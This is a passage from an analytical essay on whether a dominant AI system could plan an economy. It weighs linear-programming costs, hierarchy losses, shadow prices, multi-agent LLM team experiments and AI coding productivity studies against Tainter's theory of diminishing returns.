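(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in step with the number of variables, the effort grows as n^3.5.

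For a plan covering every Soviet product, n is 12 million and n^3.5 is about 6 × 10^24, but this describes how fast the effort grows rather than the number of operations. If there are as many constraints as variables and the permitted error is one in a million, the full formula gives about 2.3 × 10^26, still leaving out a constant multiplier. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training an AI model was about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is some eighty times the first figure but only about twice the second.

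The formula gives a guarantee that covers even the hardest possible problems, and real ones are usually much easier. Shalizi reports that in 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes. At a generous 10^11 operations a second, five minutes is 3 × 10^13 operations, or about one 200-billionth of the formula's 6 × 10^24.

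However, the count of 12 million is too low. Nove's figure doesn't distinguish goods by quality, and Shalizi couldn't establish whether it includes services. It also counts goods, while the variables in a plan are activities, so a good that can be made in three ways needs three variables. Most importantly, the plan has to specify where each good should be, and often when, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. It may also need alternatives in case a harvest fails or a bridge closes.

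Shalizi allows for a thousand locations, which raises the number of variables to 12 billion. The computation required then grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 3 × 10^10, to roughly 2 × 10^35, which is about 400 million times the training estimate. A computer that could solve the smaller problem in one second would take a thousand years to solve the larger one.

The thousand-year figure combines an optimistic solving time for ordinary problems with a growth rate for the hardest ones, and it depends heavily on that growth rate.

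| If effort grows as | Time for 1,000 times as many variables, starting from one second |
|---|---|
| n | 17 minutes |
| n^1.5 | 9 hours |
| n^2 | 12 days |
| n^2.37 | 5 months |
| n^3.5 | 1,000 years |

The guarantee has improved since Shalizi wrote. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose effort grows roughly as n^2.37 when the problem has about as many constraints as variables. For 12 billion variables, n^2.37 is about 8 × 10^23, less than the older formula gives for 12 million. Nobody could use the method at that scale, because it relies on ways of multiplying huge tables of numbers that are fast only in theory. Still, the improvement is a reason not to treat Shalizi's thousand years as a fixed limit.

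The formula also doesn't account for the fact that most activities use only a few inputs directly, so almost all the possible links between variables are missing. If each of 12 billion activities has 50 direct inputs, a computer can trace every link once with 600 billion multiplications. Settling chains like the one between steel and coal would take a hundred rounds, or 6 × 10^13 multiplications. This only balances a plan once its production methods are fixed. Choosing the best methods is harder, and Shalizi points out that every activity competes for the same limited labour, so the problem can't be split into separate parts.

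Under his formula, raising the permitted error from 1 to 10 percent only halves the effort. Other methods save much more when they can stop early and accept a less accurate plan. Stopping early also makes sense because the data may be wrong by several percent, and calculating the plan to one part in a million wouldn't correct those errors.

Fixed costs are a more serious difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries two passengers or two hundred. Linear programming can't represent this properly, because its solutions can include half a flight. A hundred yes-or-no decisions about whether to run a flight have about 10^30 possible combinations, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly in every case. But as Shalizi notes, a market doesn't find the best combination either, so an AI planner would only have to do better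 than airlines and steelmakers do now.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide what the plan should maximise. A company can compare towels with nappies by the profit on each, but someone planning for everybody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth. Kantorovich avoided the question by having planners fix the proportions in advance, but then the planners have to make that decision. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but filling in the details would involve just as many choices about who gets what. An AI system might predict very accurately what each person wants, but that would not settle their disagreements.

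### Learning the facts

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn know-how that existed only in people's heads into data that others can copy, and it lets a central office process far more data at once.

They illustrate the argument with a chain of cafés. A local manager puts effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and tries harder if she owns the café, because she can still profit from what she has learned if she falls out with head office. Central ownership weakens that motive but lets head office coordinate the cafés. In their model, with N cafés of which head office can process K, central ownership is certain to be better if

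λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return she could get on her own. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return about sixfold if head office can process only 20 cafés, but by just over 1.2 if AI lets it process all 100.

The model assumes that head office gains the same amount from coordination with each café it takes on, so it cannot be used to test whether returns diminish as the number of cafés grows. It is also about motivating human managers, whereas copies of one AI system might work hard without owning anything. The people who worked with them would still need a reason to share what they knew.

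Some retailers centralised such decisions long before current AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers there decided what each store would stock. These companies show that a head office can learn much of what Hayek thought only the person on the spot could know. But they planned inside an economy that constantly supplied them with market prices for goods such as flour and lorries, and their customers could shop elsewhere.

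AI could also move decisions away from the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that a café franchise's head office has its own know-how, such as how to forecast demand and run a supply chain. If AI gives every café owner those skills, the owners may no longer need head office. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. His argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI, so it is more relevant to whether a dominant system would arise than to what one could do.

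Economists of the Austrian school, to which Mises and Hayek belonged, have a deeper objection. Huerta de Soto, in *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), argues that planning looks like a computing problem only if we assume all the information already exists and never changes. On the Austrian view, people create some of it by trading, so no sensor can collect it beforehand. A commuter may not know what an earlier train is worth to her until she has to give something up for it. An inventor learns whether anyone wants a folding bicycle by trying to sell one.

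This is a strong argument against planning without choice, but a dominant AI system could give people choices. It could run shops, change the prices and see what sold, much as Lange intended. The objection is stronger when applied to the system's investments. Many new products succeed after experts have dismissed them, because some entrepreneur was willing to risk money on them. A single system would have to keep funding projects that it predicted would fail, and those projects would use steel and labour, however little computing the forecasts took.

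Relying on AI might also reduce what people know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, models people who learn about their own situation and, in doing so, add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them good advice, they make less effort to learn, and shared knowledge grows more slowly. According to the Stone Center's summary of the paper, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), shared knowledge could disappear over time. A society could lose this knowledge and keep all its institutions, so "knowledge collapse" differs from collapse in Tainter's sense. The loss would limit a dominant AI system mainly if the system depended on people for facts. A system that ran its own experiments could replace some of what people stopped learning.

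People may also lie, as Soviet managers did, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy. Meters and cameras would make some lies harder, but they would not reveal how hard someone could work.

### Getting the plan carried out

Orders can get distorted as they pass down a hierarchy. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this limits how large a company can profitably grow. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on a story or a picture one after another. In one case, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and what began as an owl ended as a recognisable cat.

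Williamson assumed that a subordinate carries out a fraction a of what the superior intends. With n levels, counting the top one, orders pass down n − 1 times, so the bottom level carries out a^(n−1) of what the top intended. If each handover preserves 90 percent of the intent, five handovers preserve 59 percent. At 99 percent each, they preserve 95 percent.

The table assumes that everyone above the bottom level supervises ten others.

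| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Intention surviving at 90% | Intention surviving at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | 95% |
| 8 | 10 million | 48% | 93% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 39% | 91% |

At 90 percent, adding a level multiplies the workforce by ten but the useful work only by nine. Returns diminish because total output keeps rising while output per worker falls. A company stops growing when the extra workers and managers cost more than they add. If supervision cost almost nothing, that point would come much later, but the company would still have to pay for the workers and their materials.

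A dominant AI system could also supervise more workers directly. If each supervisor could handle 1,000 subordinates, a billion workers would need only four levels, and 73 percent of the intention would survive if each handover preserved 90 percent of it. That is almost twice the 39 percent in the table, even though no one would be following instructions any better.

Williamson's fraction a measures how far subordinates do what the superior wanted, so it doesn't equal 1 just because computers can copy messages perfectly. An order can arrive intact and still be vague or unsuitable for local conditions. For example, a road crew told to "repair the worst roads first" must decide whether "worst" means the deepest potholes or the most accidents.

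The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If checks catch half of the errors at each handover, the share passed on correctly each time rises from 90 to 95 percent, and the share surviving five handovers rises from 59 to 77 percent. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) rejects an earlier model in which monitoring repairs lost information, because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. But someone at the bottom of a hierarchy can check the order they received against the original if the top sends the original directly, and computer networks make this easy. The paper's conclusion that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable therefore seems too strong.

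Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz objected in 1978 that the loss depends on how supervision works. If employees can't tell when someone is watching them, they have a reason to work properly all the time, and extra levels need not limit the size of the firm. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that later mathematical work refuted this. Either way, surveillance deals only with unwilling workers, and Williamson expected some loss even if everyone shared the same goals.

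Evidence from companies supports part of his case. Canback (2003), in *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, tested it on 784 large American manufacturers and found that the disadvantages of size reduced growth and profitability, while economies of scale and a suitable form of organisation improved them. These companies had human managers, so we can't infer the value of *a* for AI from this result.

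Removing managers' wages would not settle how many subordinates each manager should have either. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models an organisation whose costs include managers' wages and slow decisions. Without wages, only delay is left to minimise. Suppose a supervisor deals with subordinates one at a time and spends a minute on each. With ten subordinates per supervisor, an order reaches all of a billion workers in 90 minutes. With 1,000 per supervisor, it takes 3,000 minutes, or about two days. Wide spans preserve more of the order but can delay it, unless supervisors can deal with all their subordinates at once.

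### Internal prices and separate modules

So far we have assumed that the dominant system decides everything itself. It could instead divide the economy into modules, such as regional power grids or hospital systems, and let each plan for itself. At Shalizi's growth rate, this would save an enormous amount of work.

| Modules | Variables in each | Combined n^3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion | 2 × 10^35 |
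| 1,000 | 12 million | 6 × 10^27 |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 2 × 10^20 |

These figures leave out interactions between modules. Real modules would compete for electricity, labour and steel, so the system would need a way to share these out. Hayek wrote that even a single mind that knew everything would keep a number for each scarce resource, showing how valuable a little more of it would be. It would use these numbers to adjust its plans after each small change, rather than rework the whole plan. Economists call the numbers shadow prices, and they work without any money changing hands.

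Suppose hospitals and aluminium smelters share 100 units of electricity. Hospitals get a benefit of 30√x from x units, and smelters get 40√y from y units. The centre has neither formula. It announces a price, and each module requests electricity until one more unit would be worth less than the price.

| Price | Hospitals ask for | Smelters ask for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 100 | 156 |
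| 3 | 25 | 44 | 69 |
| 2.5 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

At a price of 2.5, the total requests equal the supply, and no other way of dividing the supply gives a larger total benefit. The centre found this price using two numbers per round. This is Lange's trial and error, done inside a computer before the plan is carried out. If a million modules each recalculated their plans a hundred times in response to new prices, the total would be about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 1/25,000 of the training estimate.

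Shalizi would object that calculating exact prices for a whole economy is as hard as calculating the plan. But he cites work by Robert Axtell showing that pairs of traders can get close to a balanced set of prices with effort that grows only as n². The outcome of this trading depends on who trades with whom, so it may be a worse plan. A dominant system might reasonably accept a worse plan if it is ready in time.

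Shadow prices fail in some of the same cases as market prices. If the smelter can only run at full power or not at all, it needs 64 units at a low price and none at a high one, and there may be no price at which total requests match the supply. The centre then has to decide the allocation itself. Shadow prices also depend on accurate requests. If the system rewards modules for their own output, a hospital module has a reason to exaggerate its needs, just as a Soviet manager did. Mises's objection still applies in a weaker form, because nobody loses their own money when an internal price is wrong.

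Physical distance is another reason to leave decisions to modules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the signal delay to Mars, which they put at 4.3 to 21 minutes for the round trip, although those figures are closer to the one-way time. On Earth, a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the planet through optical fibre. That is too slow for steadying a power grid after a fault, but it makes no difference to planning next month's steel production. A single system could therefore make monthly plans centrally and leave split-second decisions to local controllers.

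Economies already mix planning with prices. Shalizi quotes Herbert Simon's story of a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations that give orders. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi stresses that planning works when the problem is small enough, the data are good and the goal is clear. He expects the limit on size to rise as computers improve.

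So a system could be dominant without planning in detail, much as Bostrom's singleton could enforce a few conditions and leave the rest alone. It might set prices for a few hundred shared resources, hold a reserve against large shocks and overrule a module only in emergencies. But each boundary between modules needs rules about what crosses it, which are complexity in Tainter's sense, and someone or something has to enforce them. Splitting the economy into more modules makes each plan easier but adds boundaries, so at some point another split creates more work than it removes. We can't find that point by arithmetic, although researchers have begun to measure the overhead of coordination in experiments with groups of AI agents.

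## Do today's groups of AI agents show diminishing returns?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Developers sometimes have several agents exchange messages while working on one task. Such a team is a small organisation, with roles, rules and sometimes a manager. Researchers can give it the same task with and without the manager and count the successes, an experiment that is impossible with a past society such as Rome.

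### One agent or a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models, each alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and prompts. In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, three agents debated for three rounds. A centralised team had three agents and an orchestrator, which divided up the work and checked the results. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its agents could message one another directly.

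The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

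In the sixth set, which consisted of tasks done at a computer's command line, one agent succeeded 34 percent of the time, an independent team 35 percent and a centralised team 28 percent. On average across all the tasks and teams, adding agents lowered the success rate by 0.3 percent.

The records of individual runs help to explain the differences. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. A question about a company's finances is easier to divide. One agent can study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find.

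The token budget also put the teams at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues allowed each system about 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text, usually less than a word) per task. A single agent took 7 turns on average, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. If they all used the same number of tokens, the single agent had about 670 per turn but the hybrid team had only 110, which leaves little room for thinking. But they also report that single agents achieved three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, at almost the same success rate, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the budget left out some of the messages between agents.

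The hybrid team is the most complex of the four in Tainter's sense, because it has the most kinds of link between its members. It took 60 percent more turns than the centralised team but had about the same average success rate (45 percent against 46), so in this case the marginal return on extra organisation was about zero. Misread messages, conflicts over who was doing what and similar failures rose from 1.8 to 12.4 percent.

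Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold, and centralised teams about 4-fold. These figures are estimates of the extra work the errors caused. But independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks and single agents failed 53 percent, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

### Why some work splits and some doesn't

Suppose a job includes S hours of steps that have to follow one another and P hours of steps that agents can do side by side. Each extra agent adds c hours of coordination. With n agents, the job takes

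S + P/n + c(n − 1)

hours. The table below compares two invented jobs that would each take one agent 100 hours, with c set to 1.

| Agents | Hours if 90 of the 100 can run side by side | Hours if only 5 can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 42 | 99 |
| 9 | 28 | 104 |
| 20 | 34 | 114 |
| 40 | 51 | 134 |

On the job that splits well, the first two extra agents save 58 hours, and the next six save only 14. Beyond nine or ten agents, each addition makes the job slower. Cutting the coordination time each agent adds to a tenth would raise the best team size to 30 and bring the job down to about 16 hours. No number of agents could bring it below 10 hours, because 10 hours of the work have to happen in sequence. On the job that has to be done in order, even the first extra agents save almost no time.

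Coordination may also grow faster than in this formula. Three agents make 3 pairs that might need to talk, and nine make 36. Kim and colleagues estimate that the total number of turns for a team of n agents grows roughly as n^1.7, so doubling the team about triples the turns. They fitted this to averages from teams of up to four, so their figure of 157 turns for a team of ten is an extrapolation.

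Engineers met similar problems decades ago when they began to link computers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found several of these problems in teams of agents that organised themselves. The agents spent effort on messages, made conflicting changes and had to wait for the slowest member. These problems don't depend on the agents being lazy or wanting a bigger department, as Parkinson's officials did.

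### Larger teams

Results from larger teams look more like diminishing returns than losses, although some teams get worse as they grow. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly weak model, did best with seven. Decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. Bigger teams generally performed better, but a team of three sometimes beat a team of five, and one team of five overtook a team of seven after about five tasks. Each increase in size raised the cost. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents let most models complete more tasks in total. But a measure of their efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4 to 46.8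 percent for o3-mini, because the agents struggled to answer all the requests in time.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The paper found that teams of agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Tokens per agent is a strange measure of efficiency, because a customer pays for the whole application. Total token use kept rising beyond eight agents, so a larger team would be worthwhile only if it finished sooner or built something better.

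Adding agents to check one another's answers has a limit of its own. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) borrows the name of a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. It offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and whether that number has a ceiling. A simple version of the idea uses the same arithmetic as the Chacoans' pooled harvests. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth

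N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 4 agents are worth 2.1, 16 are worth 2.9 and 64 are worth 3.2, and no number is worth more than 3.4. Copies of one program are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so a dominant AI system could have millions of reviewers and still miss an error they all share. This limit applies to voting and checking. It doesn't stop a million copies from doing a million different jobs.

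Agents can also talk one another out of a right answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs on problems in medicine, coding, finance and other fields. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers, and groups often settled on an answer too early or ignored a correct minority. Because the study looked only at failed runs, it doesn't show how often discussion helps.

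### Would stronger models need less coordination?

A stronger model might write clearer messages and misunderstand fewer of them, but it might also do so well alone that a team would not help. Kim and colleagues say that when a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents helps little or does harm. They call this their most robust finding.

The statistical evidence for a turning point, where teams lose their advantage as single agents improve, is weak. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the fact that results from the same set of tasks are related, they still found that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, but the turning point was no longer clear. Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in ten. The office tasks don't fit the pattern either, since single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time and a decentralised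 team still did slightly better.

On the web research tasks, three newer models gained more from working in decentralised teams than the nine older models did. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 38 percent alone and 46 percent in teams, a relative gain of 20 percent, compared with 9 percent for the older models. But these results cover only one set of tasks, and most of the improvement came from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The study can't show whether stronger models need fewer turns to coordinate, because it used one overhead figure for each kind of team.

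Researchers also dispute how easily developers can fix these failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,600 records from seven popular systems for running teams of agents and identified 14 kinds of failure. They found that the gains over a single agent were often minimal. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, about 42 percent of the failures came from poor specification, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37 percent came from agents misunderstanding one another or withholding information, and the rest came from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better prompts would not be enough and that the systems needed deeper changes.

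*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tested 11 models on 32 cooperative games in which each of two players held part of the information, and compared the results with what one player could achieve alone. The pairs did worse mainly because of how they conversed, not because they reasoned badly. A single change to the prompt, aimed at one stage of the conversation, recovered part of the loss. Both findings could be right, since a conversation between two players can go wrong in far fewer ways than a software project with a manager and several specialists.

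Kim and colleagues also point out that current agents have to turn their reasoning into text to share it. If copies of one model could pass their internal states to each other directly, coordination might take much less time and energy. So these experiments show a limit for present teams, but they are poor evidence that the limit is permanent.

### Faster coding, slower releases

In companies, AI works alongside people, and the returns depend on both. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

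The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier records and with their colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

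Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Even if the extra spending caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45, compared with an average of less than $2 per pull request in July 2025. The return on each extra dollar had fallen steeply, but $45 is probably still less than a developer earns in an hour.

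Human reviewers couldn't keep up as the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. People still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, because the total had tripled, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. Automated review expanded to compensate, from 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

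Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, show some of the same strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get through review.

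The gains shrink further between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. They also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

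They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work. To see what this implies, suppose output depends equally on AI effort A and human effort H, both starting at 1:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, but the equal weights are an assumption. If human effort (H) stays at 1, doubling AI effort (A) raises output by 21 percent, multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, and even unlimited AI effort would add hardly any more. If both A and H double, output doubles. On this account, returns fall because the human part of the work stays fixed, and a system that could also do that part would not face this particular ceiling.

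### Does AI-written code get harder to maintain?

In *The collapse of complex software*, the software developer Nolan Lawson applies Tainter's theory to ageing programs. Nobody fully understands the old system, and the experts who come to fix it add more components and connections. Eventually new managers scrap it and start again. Lawson thinks companies can go on like this as long as they can hire more engineers to maintain the additions. If they had to shrink, the systems might become impossible to maintain.

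The essay offers no data, but one result from He and colleagues fits its argument. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. If old code is more tangled, the same tool should help less there. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may have suited the AI tools better. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in just over two years, so today's new repositories could become a good test in a few years.

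Direct evidence on maintenance is mixed. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which the AI tool Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made them more complex in the long term. They also cite work finding that developers rewrite agents' code more often, and that maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced people. But Borg and colleagues found no penalty for AI-assisted code in a controlled experiment where developers extended code that others had written with or without AI. An experiment like this is better at isolating the effect of AI, while studies of real projects are more likely to catch problems that take months to build up.

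Quality did not drop suddenly at the company in He's study. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written features didn't seem to need more bug fixes in the following two weeks. Neither measure would detect code that works today but that nobody will be able to change safely in five years.

Even if AI-written code does become tangled, Lawson's comparison with Tainter holds only in part. Scrapping a program and writing a simpler one is closer to deliberate simplification than to collapse, because the company survives and planned the change. Such rewrites are normally rare because they take so much work. Agents that could rewrite old programs with little work would make it easier to remove complexity, which Tainter thinks societies almost never do. But one reader replied to Lawson that replacements sometimes end up just as complicated, because the business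 they serve is complicated.

### Limits that would remain without people

A fully automated system would not have to wait for an engineer to read its code, so it could close most of the gap between writing and releasing software, if it was also good at choosing what to build and deciding when the software was ready. Its work would still need to be checked. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose members checked each other's work made 23 percent fewer factual errors on average, and that checking accounted for some of their extra turns. AI reviewers are faster than human ones, but if they are copies of the system that wrote the code, they are more likely to share its blind spots.

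Automation also wouldn't make people want more apps. According to MIT Sloan, the extra releases that Demirer and colleagues found in app stores brought no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. However well its agents work together, a system serving human customers can be limited by how much those customers have time to use.

Some failures between agents depend on whether the agents work for the same people. Cemri and colleagues studied teams that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that acted for different people and kept private information, and found kinds of failure that don't arise in a shared system. A dominant AI system might avoid many of these failures because all its copies would serve the same goal. But some could return if it gave each hospital or power grid its own targets and records.

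### From a benchmark to an economy

Most of these teams had fewer than ten agents, and their tasks were small. A question in the financial analysis set takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Kim and colleagues used only 20 software repair tasks and 20 command-line tasks, so a typical success rate on either set could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. The tasks also came with criteria for success already written down, and deciding on such criteria is one of the hardest parts of planning an economy.

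Extending their curves to a million agents would be a mistake. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs that might need to talk, but a hierarchy in which each supervisor has ten subordinates needs only about 1.1 million links, and internal prices can remove the need for many of the remaining messages. Human organisations faced the same problem and still grew far beyond nine people. They lost some control between levels as they grew, but we can't estimate how large those losses would be in an AI system from a chart of nine agents debating a web search.

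The experiments are also too short to show complexity building up. Tainter's societies accumulate it over generations, but a benchmark team starts from scratch and disbands when the task is over. If four agents do worse than one, the researchers can go back to one agent right away. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out that systems of agents need maintenance as they grow, but a test that lasts a few minutes doesn't include that maintenance. To find out whether an AI organisation accumulates rules and offices it no longer needs, researchers would have to run one for years, keep giving it new problems, and see whether it ever removes anything.

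## Could cheap cognition keep the returns from falling?

Nobody has run an AI administration long enough to see whether its returns fall, but arithmetic can show what a lower cost could change. Suppose AI cuts the yearly cost of each of the five hypothetical layers of administration from 20 units to 1, and each layer does as much good as before.

| Layers | Total benefit | Net benefit at a cost of 20 each | Net benefit at a cost of 1 each |
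|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 99 |
| 2 | 160 | 120 | 158 |
| 3 | 190 | 130 | 187 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 196 |
| 5 | 195 | 95 | 190 |

The best number of layers rises from three to four, and the highest net benefit rises from 130 to 196. Of that 66-unit gain, 57 units come from running the first three layers at lower cost and 9 from adding the fourth. A fifth layer does harm, so it wouldn't be worth adding even if it cost nothing. Cheap cognition lowers the cost of administration but doesn't create benefits, so the society still runs out of useful layers to add.

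The fourth layer is worth adding only if it costs less than 10 units. If half of its original cost of 20 units went to vehicles, buildings and police, making cognition free would cut the cost to 10, and the layer would just break even.

The answer also depends on how the benefits grow as organisation is added. In the earlier example of an energy subsidy, x units of organisation brought a benefit of √x, which grows more and more slowly but never peaks. If the cost per unit in that example also fell to a twentieth, the best number of units would rise 400-fold and the net benefit twentyfold. With the five layers, the same cut raises the net benefit by only half. Returns diminish in both examples, but in the subsidy example a lower cost always makes more units worth adding.

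Tainter's curve has a peak, but he drew it for human administrators. If a fifth layer of administration does harm because tired officials misread one another's letters, better administrators could make it slightly beneficial. But they would not reduce the harm that comes from people spending their days complying with its rules.

Online video shows how a technology can succeed without adding much to economic growth. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum post about an essay by Dourado, an American economist, quotes him recalling that he once dismissed online video because computers and connections were too slow. He was wrong, but he would have been right to say that it would never contribute much to growth. The post also endorses his view that the main obstacles to higher productivity in some of the largest industries are legal and social. A dominant AI system that made the laws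 could remove some of these obstacles, though it would have to work out which of them protected something people wanted.

### How much time would it buy?

In practice a society keeps meeting new problems, so the amount of administration it needs may keep growing. The network model of 400 people gives a way to estimate how long AI administrators could meet that need. In the model, each administrator takes one labourer away from production. Schunck and colleagues did not vary this number, but suppose, as an illustration, that each administrator takes away k labourers, where k is 1 for a person and less than 1 for an AI program. At the weaker of the two settings for coordination (φ = 1.05), the society could spare about 99 labourers before it fell short, so it could support about 99/k administrators. If k is 0.01, that is about 9,900 administrators, or almost 25 for every member of the society.

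If every labourer is coordinated from the start, the model society reaches its limit after about 2,100 steps when k = 1. When k = 0.01, meaning each administrator uses a hundredth of the resources, it reaches its limit after about 210,000 steps.

Tainter is more pessimistic, because he expects complexity to grow exponentially. Suppose the number of administrators a society needs grows at a steady rate g. The society can still afford 1/k times as many as before, but its needs catch up after an extra

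ln(1/k) / g

years.

| Cost of an administrator, compared with a person | Years gained if need grows 2% a year | Years gained if need grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 35 | 3 |
| A tenth | 115 | 12 |
| A hundredth | 230 | 23 |
| A thousandth | 345 | 35 |

Each tenfold cut in cost takes the same number of years of steady growth to cancel out, although it saves less than the cut before, so cutting costs also has diminishing returns. The number of Admiralty officials and clerks grew by about 3.9 percent a year between 1914 and 1967. At that rate, growth would cancel out a hundredfold cut in cost in about 120 years.

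These figures assume that the economy stays the same size. If it grows too, the time until the limit depends on how much faster the need for administration grows than the economy. With the need growing at 2 percent a year and the economy at 1 percent, the 230 years become 460. If the economy grows at least as fast as the need, the limit never arrives, even with human administrators.

But the figures leave out the work of coordinating the administrators. In the experiments with small teams, the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. If total costs grew like that, a hundredfold cut would pay for only 15 times as many administrators, and the 230 years would shrink to 135. A well-designed hierarchy would probably do better.

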